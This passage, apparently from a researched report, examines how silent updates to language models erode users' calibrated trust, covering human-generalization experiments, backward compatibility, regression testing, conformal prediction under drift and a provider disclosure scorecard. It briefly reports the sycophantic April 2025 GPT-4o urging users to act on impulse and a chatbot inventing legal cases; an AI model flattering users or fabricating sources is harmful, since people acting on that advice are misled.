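The table below assumes a record of 95% on one topic, with enough checks to make that figure precise, and an average of one change a year. The last column also assumes that no single change lowers accuracy on the topic by more than 10 points, so the expected loss is at most 10 points times the expected number of changes.

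| Age of the record | Chance of no change | Limits if a change could do anything | Lower limit if each change costs at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 87% to 95% | 94% |
| 6 months | 61% | 58% to 97% | 90% |
| 1 year | 37% | 35% to 98% | 85% |
| 2 years | 14% | 13% to 99% | 75% |

The strong conclusion is therefore false, at least for a recent record of similar questions. A month-old record is nearly as good as a new one, even on the most pessimistic assumption about updates. A two-year-old record is almost worthless on that assumption, but still fairly useful if drift has a limit.

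Whether drift has such a limit depends on the task. In the tests of successive GPT-5 versions described earlier, average scores on broad subjects moved by about 7 points at most, so a limit of 10 is plausible. But in 2023, GPT-4's accuracy when asked to count happy numbers step by step fell by 48 points between two versions. A user with a narrow task and a favourite prompt should allow for much larger changes than someone who asks general questions.

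Users still need the lower limits even if updates usually improve models, because the old figure is a safe minimum only if no update lowers accuracy on their topic. Suppose four updates in five raise accuracy by 3 points and the fifth lowers it by 10. The average update then adds 0.4 points, but each one still has a one-in-five chance of leaving the user's old figure 10 points too high. An occasional loss is a realistic assumption, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on average than its predecessor on two of three tests.

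## How people judge a model's reliability, and what changes cost them

Few people keep the records needed for these estimates. Most users see a handful of answers, form an impression of what the model is good at and rely on it accordingly. Experiments show that people form these impressions in fairly regular ways, but many of those ways work better for judging other people than for judging language models. Even an accurate impression can become wrong when the provider updates the model.

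### From one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study what they call the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 70% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then sees it fail a chemistry question and lowers the estimate to 50%. The function's value is 50%, and the change in belief is −20 points.

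To measure such changes, the researchers recruited people online and showed each person 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

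Most random pairs did not change anyone's estimate of the model. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, gives people little reason to change their view of a model's arithmetic. To avoid wasting responses on such pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and asked about those more often. They collected 18,972 responses. BERT's AUC was 0.81 on a final set of 492 pairs, so people's generalizations are far from random. Wrong answers also affect people more than right ones. BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

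Some respondents gave reasons, such as "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." This would be good reasoning about a person, because someone who fails an easy question will probably fail harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for applying this reasoning to machines. They gave GPT-3.5 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to succeed on the problems that people found easy. Participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as it affected other participants' predictions about a person, so they only partly allowed for the difference between the model and a person.

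### A better model that does worse in use

A benchmark's designers fix its questions in advance, but users choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

D(f) = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A new model can raise t on some questions and still lower D, if it leads the user to ask more questions that it can't answer.

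Their example compares two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The simple model can do nothing else. The advanced model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first, so it is at least as good as the simple model on every question. A user who tries the simple model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who sees the advanced model solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all three kinds of mathematics. If each user has 100 questions of each kind, the simple model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the advanced model answers 300 and gets 200 right, so accuracy in use falls from 100% to 67%.

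Whether the advanced model's user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. This user gets 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones than the simple model's user. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two users are equally well off. An engineer who builds something based on the wrong answers would have been better off with the simple model.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for the same effect in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model's answers, and scored each belief by

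y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where b is the estimated belief, y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α). At an α of 1 this threshold is 50%, and at an α of 99 it is 99%, which might suit medical advice. The table gives the average scores for four of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

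| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that large models can create false confidence. This is plausible because people have more reason to trust a model that is usually right, including on questions it will get wrong.

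The calculus example proves that a better model can do worse in use, but the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4 did. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. These scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and the rescaling removes the effect of how many wrong answers there are. GPT-4 gives far fewer wrong answers than Alpaca, so a cautious user might still suffer less harm with GPT-4. People's beliefs are also BERT's estimates, because nobody asked people what they thought of GPT-4 in particular.

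A smaller test supports the idea that people judge each other better than they judge models. On chemistry and logic questions, the more confident people were that another person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. The relationship was less clear for language models. But only 15 people supplied the human answers.

### Newer models and a newer experiment

No one seems to have directly replicated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect a better result today. It tried to predict models' choices in unfamiliar settings from their choices in familiar ones, and the predictions worked better for more capable models. But a statistical model made those predictions, so people may not notice the same patterns. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, still describes the boundary between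 what AI does well and badly as jagged, even though AI has surpassed human experts on many well-defined tasks.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams and made one, three or five attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants expected diagrams that are hard for people to be hard for the tool too, failures on simple diagrams should have lowered their bids more. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a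 surprisingly small difference that chance could easily explain.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. A calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people find it easy to use. Their tool failed only at one end of the range of difficulty, whereas the pattern of a chatbot's errors is usually much harder to learn.

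The bids also suggest that people reacted too little to the error rate. Someone who didn't mind risk would bid 45 cents if they expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten, and 25 cents if they expected it to succeed half the time. That is a fall of 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by only 6. After seeing nine successes in ten, the average participant bid as if the tool would succeed about half the time. Participants may have had good reason to bid low, since they had to write their own prompts at this stage and might have doubted their skill.

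### Relying on a model too much

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance at work, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4 for tasks it could do well and tasks it couldn't. The consultants became more productive on the suitable tasks, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) recounts that access to GPT-4 could make their performance worse on a task beyond the model's competence. The consultants were highly trained, so professional skill didn't ensure that they could tell which kind of task they had. Current models can probably do some of the tasks GPT-4 couldn't, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about today's AI.

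Experience with a system doesn't always correct the mistake. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants gave it all the problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

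Projection can't explain all of these choices, because a participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would see the AI do at least as well as the humans about three times in ten by chance. The difference between the two presentations is better evidence of projection, since the success rates were the same in both, although each group had fewer than 60 people.

Outside an experiment, people may not learn until much later whether a model's answer was good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a chatbot's answers immediately and again after having time to use them. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. Trust was the only quality whose overall change was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.045), so the result needs repeating. If it holds, people who mark an answer as good as soon as they read it will tend to overestimate the model's reliability.

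### When an update moves the errors

Some users learn where a system fails, and an update can make this knowledge harmful. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game. Paid workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also reject Marvin's label and have the right answer computed, which earned nothing.

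Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every label would earn nothing on average. To make money, the worker had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to inspect the objects without Marvin.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin started to fail on objects it used to get right. Until they learned the new pattern, these workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

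The table uses the game's payments to show how large the loss can be. It gives the expected earnings per 100 objects for a worker who had learned the old pattern perfectly. The last row assumes the worst case, in which Marvin makes all its errors on objects it used to get right.

| Update | Marvin's accuracy | Worker follows the old pattern | Worker has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
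| None | 80% | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Removes some errors, adds none | 85% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Moves all the errors | 85% | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the worst case, the experienced worker accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones, has the other 20 objects computed unnecessarily, and earns $0.20. A newcomer who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted every label would earn $1.00.

Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right. It equals 1 minus the negative-flip rate, if that rate is a share of the questions the old version got right. They retrained simple programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 5,000 training examples instead of 200. The new versions were all better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. These were drastic updates. The recent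 GPT updates that Xu and Wu measured made far fewer correct answers wrong, so a chatbot user should usually lose less from an update than Marvin's partners could.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Marvin experiment with a language model. Marvin's partners learned after every object whether they had been right, while a chatbot user may never find out, so an outdated impression could last much longer. However, a chatbot's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so most users have a less precise idea of when it fails, and less to lose when it changes.

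Users may not have a settled picture of the model. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, participants switched between contradictory ideas of what the model was. One thought of it as a calculator to justify using it in research, because treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. Switching helped participants keep trusting a tool that repeatedly disappointed them, which suggests that they wouldn't necessarily become more careful if an update made the model worse.

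Habits of phrasing are more stable. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that people settle on two to four ways of wording a request within about five sessions, even as they bring new tasks. Someone who used "please" in those sessions was about 11 times as likely to use it later as someone who hadn't. An update that reduces accuracy for a person's usual wording could therefore affect nearly everything that person asks. But people can adapt, as a group of 246 users did when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and began trying new phrasings again.

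A user who hasn't noticed an update has less reason to experiment. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of seeing what an update has changed, and argues that this difficulty is worst for people who already know a system well and trust it. They may also assume that the latest version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it less accurate.

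### What changes cost different users

Researchers have documented many changes in models but have seldom measured the harm that followed. The evidence is stronger for some groups of users than for others.

People can be harmed by trusting a chatbot's advice too much. In 2023, lawyers were fined for citing cases a chatbot had invented, though no update caused that error. The clearest case of an update that made advice worse is the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025, which urged some users to act on impulse. OpenAI confirmed the fault but did not say how many people took bad advice. Some very likely did, given ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but the size of the harm is unknown.

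When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). A bug that discarded Claude's reasoning also made people reach their usage limits sooner than they expected. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing first. She concluded that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Her data came from one organisation, and a change in working style doesn't directly measure lost time or money.

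Developers also spent time looking for faults in the wrong place. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev that without notice of a change, developers can't tell whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or their other tools.

These developers were using Claude Code to write software, which is different from selling a product that depends on a model. The best measured example of how such a product could break is still the 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions. The newer version added formatting marks that would have stopped most of its programs from running automatically. But the comparison tested named snapshots, and no customers lost anything.

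The evidence that model changes harm researchers is stronger, since failing to reproduce a result is itself a harm to them. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested whether models favour advice from people or from algorithms, both in their ratings and in the bets they make after seeing each adviser's record. When the study was repeated, newer models from the same families rated the algorithm above the human more often and were better at betting on the stronger adviser. One comparison between the ratings and the bets was slightly reversed. The paper reports both sets of results and presents the original as a snapshot of its time.

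Those were openly different models, so a reader could expect some change. A change is worse for a researcher when the model's name stays the same, as "ChatGPT-5" did in the study of delusional conversations. Anyone who tried to replicate the August result two months later would have failed even if they made no mistake.

The danger that updates pose to clinics is mostly hypothetical. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them. A clinic could make a similar mistake if it tested a language model on its own records before an update and never repeated the test. There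 seems to be no published case of an updated language model harming a patient this way, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a clinic that doesn't know about an update would have trouble linking an error to it.

According to Dreyfuss and Raux, a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

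### The cost of giving up on a good system

People can lose more by refusing to use an AI than by overusing it. In the experiment with easy and hard mathematics problems, the best strategy was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI. This would solve 14.4 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI got every problem and 10.1 if humans did. Refusing to use the AI would therefore lose 4.3 problems relative to the best strategy, more than three times the 1.2 lost by giving it everything. Overuse would do much more harm if wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, as in Marvin's game.

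People sometimes abandon a system for poor reasons. Anthis and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people stopped using simple prediction tools after small mistakes they would have forgiven in a human adviser. In other studies, however, people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested aversion on Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of its failures. All the answers were useless, but some were odder than others. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or, more oddly, recommend baby food. The odd failures reduced parents' belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen odd failures chose a link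 to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents probably gave up good advice because of a strange, unrepresentative error. The loss may have been small, since the articles were a reasonable substitute. Few parents in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people).

One error can be a good reason to stop using a chatbot if it comes early. Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot has an equal chance of being 95% accurate or 60% accurate. If its first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it is 95% accurate from 50% to 11%. If the error comes after 20 correct answers, that chance is still above 99%, so leaving would be a mistake.

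The second calculation assumes that the system hasn't changed. Suppose a user is sure the chatbot used to be right 95% of the time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a recent update has cut this to 60%. A single wrong answer raises that chance to 47%. The user is then almost evenly divided between staying and leaving, after an error that could safely be ignored if the system never changed.

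## How trust can be kept up to date

Users and developers who depend on a changing model can reduce the variation in its answers, measure it, or limit the harm from wrong answers. No single method fully addresses all four sources of variation: chance, wording, topic and version.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Using a fixed snapshot | New weights | Chance, wording, topic, and changes to filters, servers or system prompts |
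| Rerunning a private set of questions | Changes of version, for the topics and wordings tested | Everything outside the set |
| Asking in several wordings | Wording, and some of the chance variation | Errors that the model repeats in every wording |
| Checking answers independently | Errors from any source | Questions with no good check |
| Acting only where errors can be undone | The damage from errors | The errors themselves |

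### Fixing a snapshot

A developer whose program names a snapshot instead of an alias keeps the same weights, so old test results stay relevant for longer. Chance, wording and topic still affect the answers.

Not every provider makes this easy. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine put versions or dates in their model names, but only five documented a way to select a snapshot that stays fixed. Two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently referred to. People who use a chatbot's app often can't choose a snapshot.

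Fixed weights also don't protect a developer from changes elsewhere in the system. The server faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025 involved no new weights, so choosing a snapshot would not have prevented them.

When the provider eventually retires the snapshot, a developer who has skipped four updates has to take all four sets of changes at once. Another host may keep the old model for longer. Cohere, for example, retired a version of its Command R model from its own API on September 15, 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock service kept offering it for another 11 months, until August 19, 2026. The new host may use different filters or numerical precision, so the developer should test the model again after moving. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids forced retirement but has to maintain the model.

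### Rerunning a private set of questions

The most direct way to find out whether an update matters is to ask the model the same questions before and after it. The questions should come from the user's own work, so that they cover the topics and wordings the user needs. Keeping them private also helps, because a company may correct the answers to well-known questions without improving the model in general.

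Chishti and colleagues propose a version of this for developers. The developer writes down what the model must do, groups the test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and runs each prompt several times. Each group has its own threshold, so improvement in one can't make up for failures in another. If any group falls below its threshold, the developer reviews the update before adopting it. In their example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the required format every time and never introduce a security flaw.

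Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts with three to five runs each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. Sonnet 4, for instance, wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. The trial shows that a small team can run such tests, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

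A sensible threshold can still give poor results if there are too few tests. Suppose a group has 20 tests and the model must pass at least 19. A good model that passes 97% of such tests in the long run will fail this requirement 12% of the time by chance, while a worse one that passes 90% will meet it 39% of the time. With 200 tests and a requirement of 190, the good model fails only 4% of the time and the worse one meets the requirement less than 1% of the time. The 200 tests must use different prompts, because running the same 20 prompts ten times provides less evidence.

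A tester comparing two versions of a model should count both the answers that got worse and the answers that got better. An unchanged model will give some different answers on a second run, but it should go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Suppose 12 of 100 answers get worse and 2 get better. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 77 comparisons, so the model has probably got worse. If 8 got worse and 6 got better, there would be little reason to think the model had declined.

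Nobody can rerun the questions after a change they don't know about, so *AI Assurance*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), recommends running such tests continuously. It calls this the only reliable defence against silent degradation. That is too strong, since a cheap method such as log probability tracking can reveal some changes and show when a full test is worth running. The guide's advice to test the search and the written answer separately in systems that search documents is more useful, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one failed.

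Testing also can't restore the old version. If the provider has already pointed an alias to a new version, the developer can only rewrite the prompt, switch to another model or turn the feature off.

### Counting changed outcomes

Some systems do more than answer. A shop's assistant might answer a customer, decline to answer, refer the customer to a member of staff or issue a refund. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for judging a deployed system as a whole, give a simple statistic for changes in these choices:

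D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind the system normally receives, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t selects for it. To estimate D, a tester gives both versions the same requests and calculates the share of requests for which they select different types.

Suppose the old version of the assistant answers 150 of 200 test requests, refers 40 to staff and issues 10 refunds. The new version produces the same totals, but it answers 9 requests that the old one referred and refers 9 that the old one answered. The totals hide these changes, but D is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. The new version may have made better choices, but the developer now knows which 18 requests to check.

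The statistic doesn't detect changes in the content of answers. If both versions answer all 200 requests, D is zero, even if the new version gives every customer the wrong deadline for returns. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using it with a test of correctness. Chance can also produce changes, so the tester should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 7% of requests, a D of 9% is not much of a change.

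### Asking in several wordings

Asking the same question in several wordings, each in a new conversation, is a good way to discover that an answer depends on phrasing. If the answers agree, that is weaker evidence that they are correct than agreement among independent witnesses would be, because all the answers come from one model. A model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it however the user asks.

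The paraphrase tests of GPT-4.1 described earlier give a rough idea of how much agreement is worth. The model was right in every paraphrase on 58.5% of the questions, wrong in every paraphrase on 14.3%, and right in only some on the other 27.2%. In the worst case, it gave the same wrong answer every time on the whole 14.3%. Answers that agreed would then have been right

58.5 ÷ (58.5 + 14.3) ≈ 80%

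of the time. Seeing the model agree with itself would have raised a user's confidence from 74%, the model's average accuracy, to 80%, which is a small gain for the extra work. The true gain was larger if the wrong answers differed from each other, because the user would then have noticed some of them.

Disagreement had a greater effect. On the questions with mixed results, the model answered only about 56% of the paraphrases correctly. Someone who gets conflicting answers should therefore check another source instead of picking the most common answer.

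### Checking answers and limiting actions

An independent check uses something other than the model's output. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up the case. Such a check can catch a wrong answer whether the cause was chance, wording, topic or an update. A list of citations is no substitute. Abbas and colleagues warn that an outdated document or a badly matched passage can make a wrong answer look well supported.

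Checking costs time, so people stop when it no longer seems worth it. Abbas and colleagues give a formula for the expected cost of a request:

cost = c + qᵣcᵣ + qₕcₕ + Σ pₖLₖ

The first term, c, is the cost of the first answer. A retry has probability qᵣ and cost cᵣ, and a human review has probability qₕ and cost cₕ. The last term adds up the expected damage from failures, where pₖ is the probability of failure k and Lₖ is the damage it does.

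Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, and a person can check an answer for $2 and catch nine errors in ten. If 3% of answers are wrong, the average cost per answer is $1.50 without a check and $2.15 with one ($2 for the check plus $0.15 for missed errors), so checking isn't worth it. If an update raises the error rate to 8%, the average cost is $4.00 without a check and $2.40 with one. Checking is then worth it, and a decision to stop checking based on the old error rate is out of date.

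A user who stops checking answers altogether won't find this out. Checking one answer in ten, chosen at random, is a compromise that takes little effort. If the check again catches nine in ten errors, it finds one about every 139 answers at an error rate of 8%, and about every 370 at a rate of 3%. This is slow for one person but fast for a company that handles thousands of questions a day.

Some severe harms, such as a dangerous medical error, can't be given a sensible value, so Abbas and colleagues leave them out of the sum and set a maximum probability for each. They also want Lₖ to include harm to users and other people, because a company that counts only its own losses will check too little.

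The remaining precaution is to let the model act alone only where someone can reverse the result. A badly rewritten meeting note takes a minute to fix, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating the writing of text from the permission to act. For example, an assistant could draft a message about a refund, but the refund would be paid only if it passed a separate check. This limits the damage from an update that nobody has noticed, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

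It is less useful for advice, because a person may act on a wrong answer before anyone can correct it. Requiring a person's approval also protects less than it seems to. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions, and someone who approves every payment without looking is not an independent check.

### Letting old evidence fade

A user who keeps a record of checked answers can give the old ones less weight, since they are more likely to describe a version that no longer exists. One simple rule cuts the weight of every earlier answer by 1% each time a new one arrives. The newest answer then has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, the one before that 0.99², and so on. However long the record grows, the total weight can't exceed

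1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

The record therefore never counts as more than about 100 answers. Using this total as n in the earlier 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate that never falls below about 3%, even if the model has never made a mistake.

| Correct answers in a row | Total weight after discounting | Upper bound, all answers equal | Upper bound, with discounting |
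|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 63 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 95 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The last 2,700 correct answers hardly improve the discounted bound, because by then each new answer only replaces the weight that the old ones have lost. With a discount of 0.1% instead of 1%, the record could be worth up to 1,000 answers and the bound could fall to 0.3%, but the user would be assuming that the model changes more slowly.

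The figure of 100 depends on what the record is meant to measure. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses a different formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For this record it gives about 199, and a bound of about 1.5%. This formula describes how much a weighted average would vary by chance if the system had stayed the same. The bound stops falling under either formula, but 100 is the more cautious choice because the reason for discounting is that the system may have changed.

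Discounting older answers responds slowly to a sudden change. Suppose each new answer reduces the weight of earlier ones by 1%. If a model that was right 95% of the time drops to 60%, the estimate from a long record will still be about 78% after 69 new answers. Discounting also discards good evidence when nothing has changed. For someone who checks 20 answers a day, an answer loses half its weight in three and a half days, and few models change that often. Discounting by the day makes more sense, because updates don't depend on how many questions one person asks. If the date of an update is known, it is better still to keep the older answers separate and give all of them much less weight.

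### Guarantees when the data change

Conformal prediction offers something stronger than a personal record. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, a common version works like this:

1. Give the model 99 questions with known answers, and note the probability it assigns to each right answer.
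2. Score each question as 1 minus that probability, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which keeps the answer in the set. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

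Barber and colleagues show what remains of the guarantee when the cases are not exchangeable. Each past case i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user must fix in advance. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the statistical pattern of the data would change if past case i and the new case swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the two patterns have nothing in common. The loss is small if the cases with large weights resemble the new one.

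If cases are independent and each is given 1% less weight than the one after it, an abrupt change k cases ago lowers the guarantee by at most 0.99ᵏ. After 300 new cases, the reduction is at most 5 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. After 100 new cases, it is at most 37 points, which leaves 53%. If the change came just before the next question, the reduction could be the full 90 points, leaving no guarantee.

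These are worst cases, and the method did much better in the researchers' tests. In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction reached 83.5% coverage and the weighted version reached 88.4%. On Australian electricity data, the figures were 85.2% and 89.0%. The weighted version needed wider ranges to achieve this. Both tests involved predicting numbers, so they don't show how well the method works for chatbots.

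Barber and colleagues state that if the next case is nothing like the earlier ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with a coverage target of 90%. They kept each model and the questions the same and changed only the temperature and the precision of the model's numbers. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used to calculate the threshold, 63.9% when they didn't, and 50.8% with the worst mismatch for each model.

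The Canberra example shows how this can happen. In the version where "Sydney" has the higher score, "Canberra" has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 1 and 12% at 0.5. If the set includes every option with a probability of at least 20%, it contains the right answer at the higher temperature but not at the lower one.

The fall to 63.9% comes from a setting chosen to show the problem, with a low temperature and very coarse rounding. Averaged over four temperatures with the same rounding, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84.2%. The effect also varied between benchmarks. On one set of tasks for phone assistants, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. These averages mix changes in temperature and rounding, so they don't show how much harm rounding does alone.

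Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly every case by calculating a threshold for each combination of settings and using the highest. This makes the sets larger, and a set that contains every option is useless even though it always includes the right answer. The method also requires a list of all the settings that the provider might use, so it doesn't protect against a new model.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

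Users would need fewer of these precautions if providers said what they were running and when it changed. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, measures how much nine providers disclose. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, release notes and the retirement of old models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

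Providers announce new models much more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine providers keep public release notes, but only two use them to flag changes that affect safety. Seven publish numerical results from safety tests, so a lack of testing isn't the main problem.

None of the nine gives outsiders a way to match an API response to the evaluation of the system behind it. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so a reader can't tell which snapshot produced the published results. Anthropic comes closest because it names the snapshot it tested, but outsiders still have to trust that the same system is answering them.

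Outsiders may not be free to run their own tests either. Six of the nine have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in a way that could cover it.

Abraham and Bucknall relied on a single rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so the exact totals could change with another rater. The reported figures also have small inconsistencies. The number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions appears as both four and three. Cohere ranks below OpenAI despite a higher percentage (62.9% against 62.2%), because two of the questions didn't apply to it. The 44.4% is the average number of points divided by 37, whereas the average of the nine percentages is 45.0%. None of this affects the main finding that no provider offers a full match between responses and evaluations.

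The scorecard also measures only what outsiders can see. A company that rarely changes its models but doesn't say so could score worse than one that changes them every week and announces it.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. Old versions remain available under their codes, so researchers can return to the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that a lack of technology isn't stopping other companies from doing the same.

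A hash is weaker evidence when nobody outside the company can see the file, because a customer who receives only answers can't calculate the hash and has to trust the provider to report it honestly. A hash also doesn't cover a filter or router outside the file. Still, it would make accidental confusion between versions much less likely, and a provider can publish one without revealing the model's weights.

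Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a provider must act:

- A large change in what the system can do, or in what it refuses, would require a full new evaluation.
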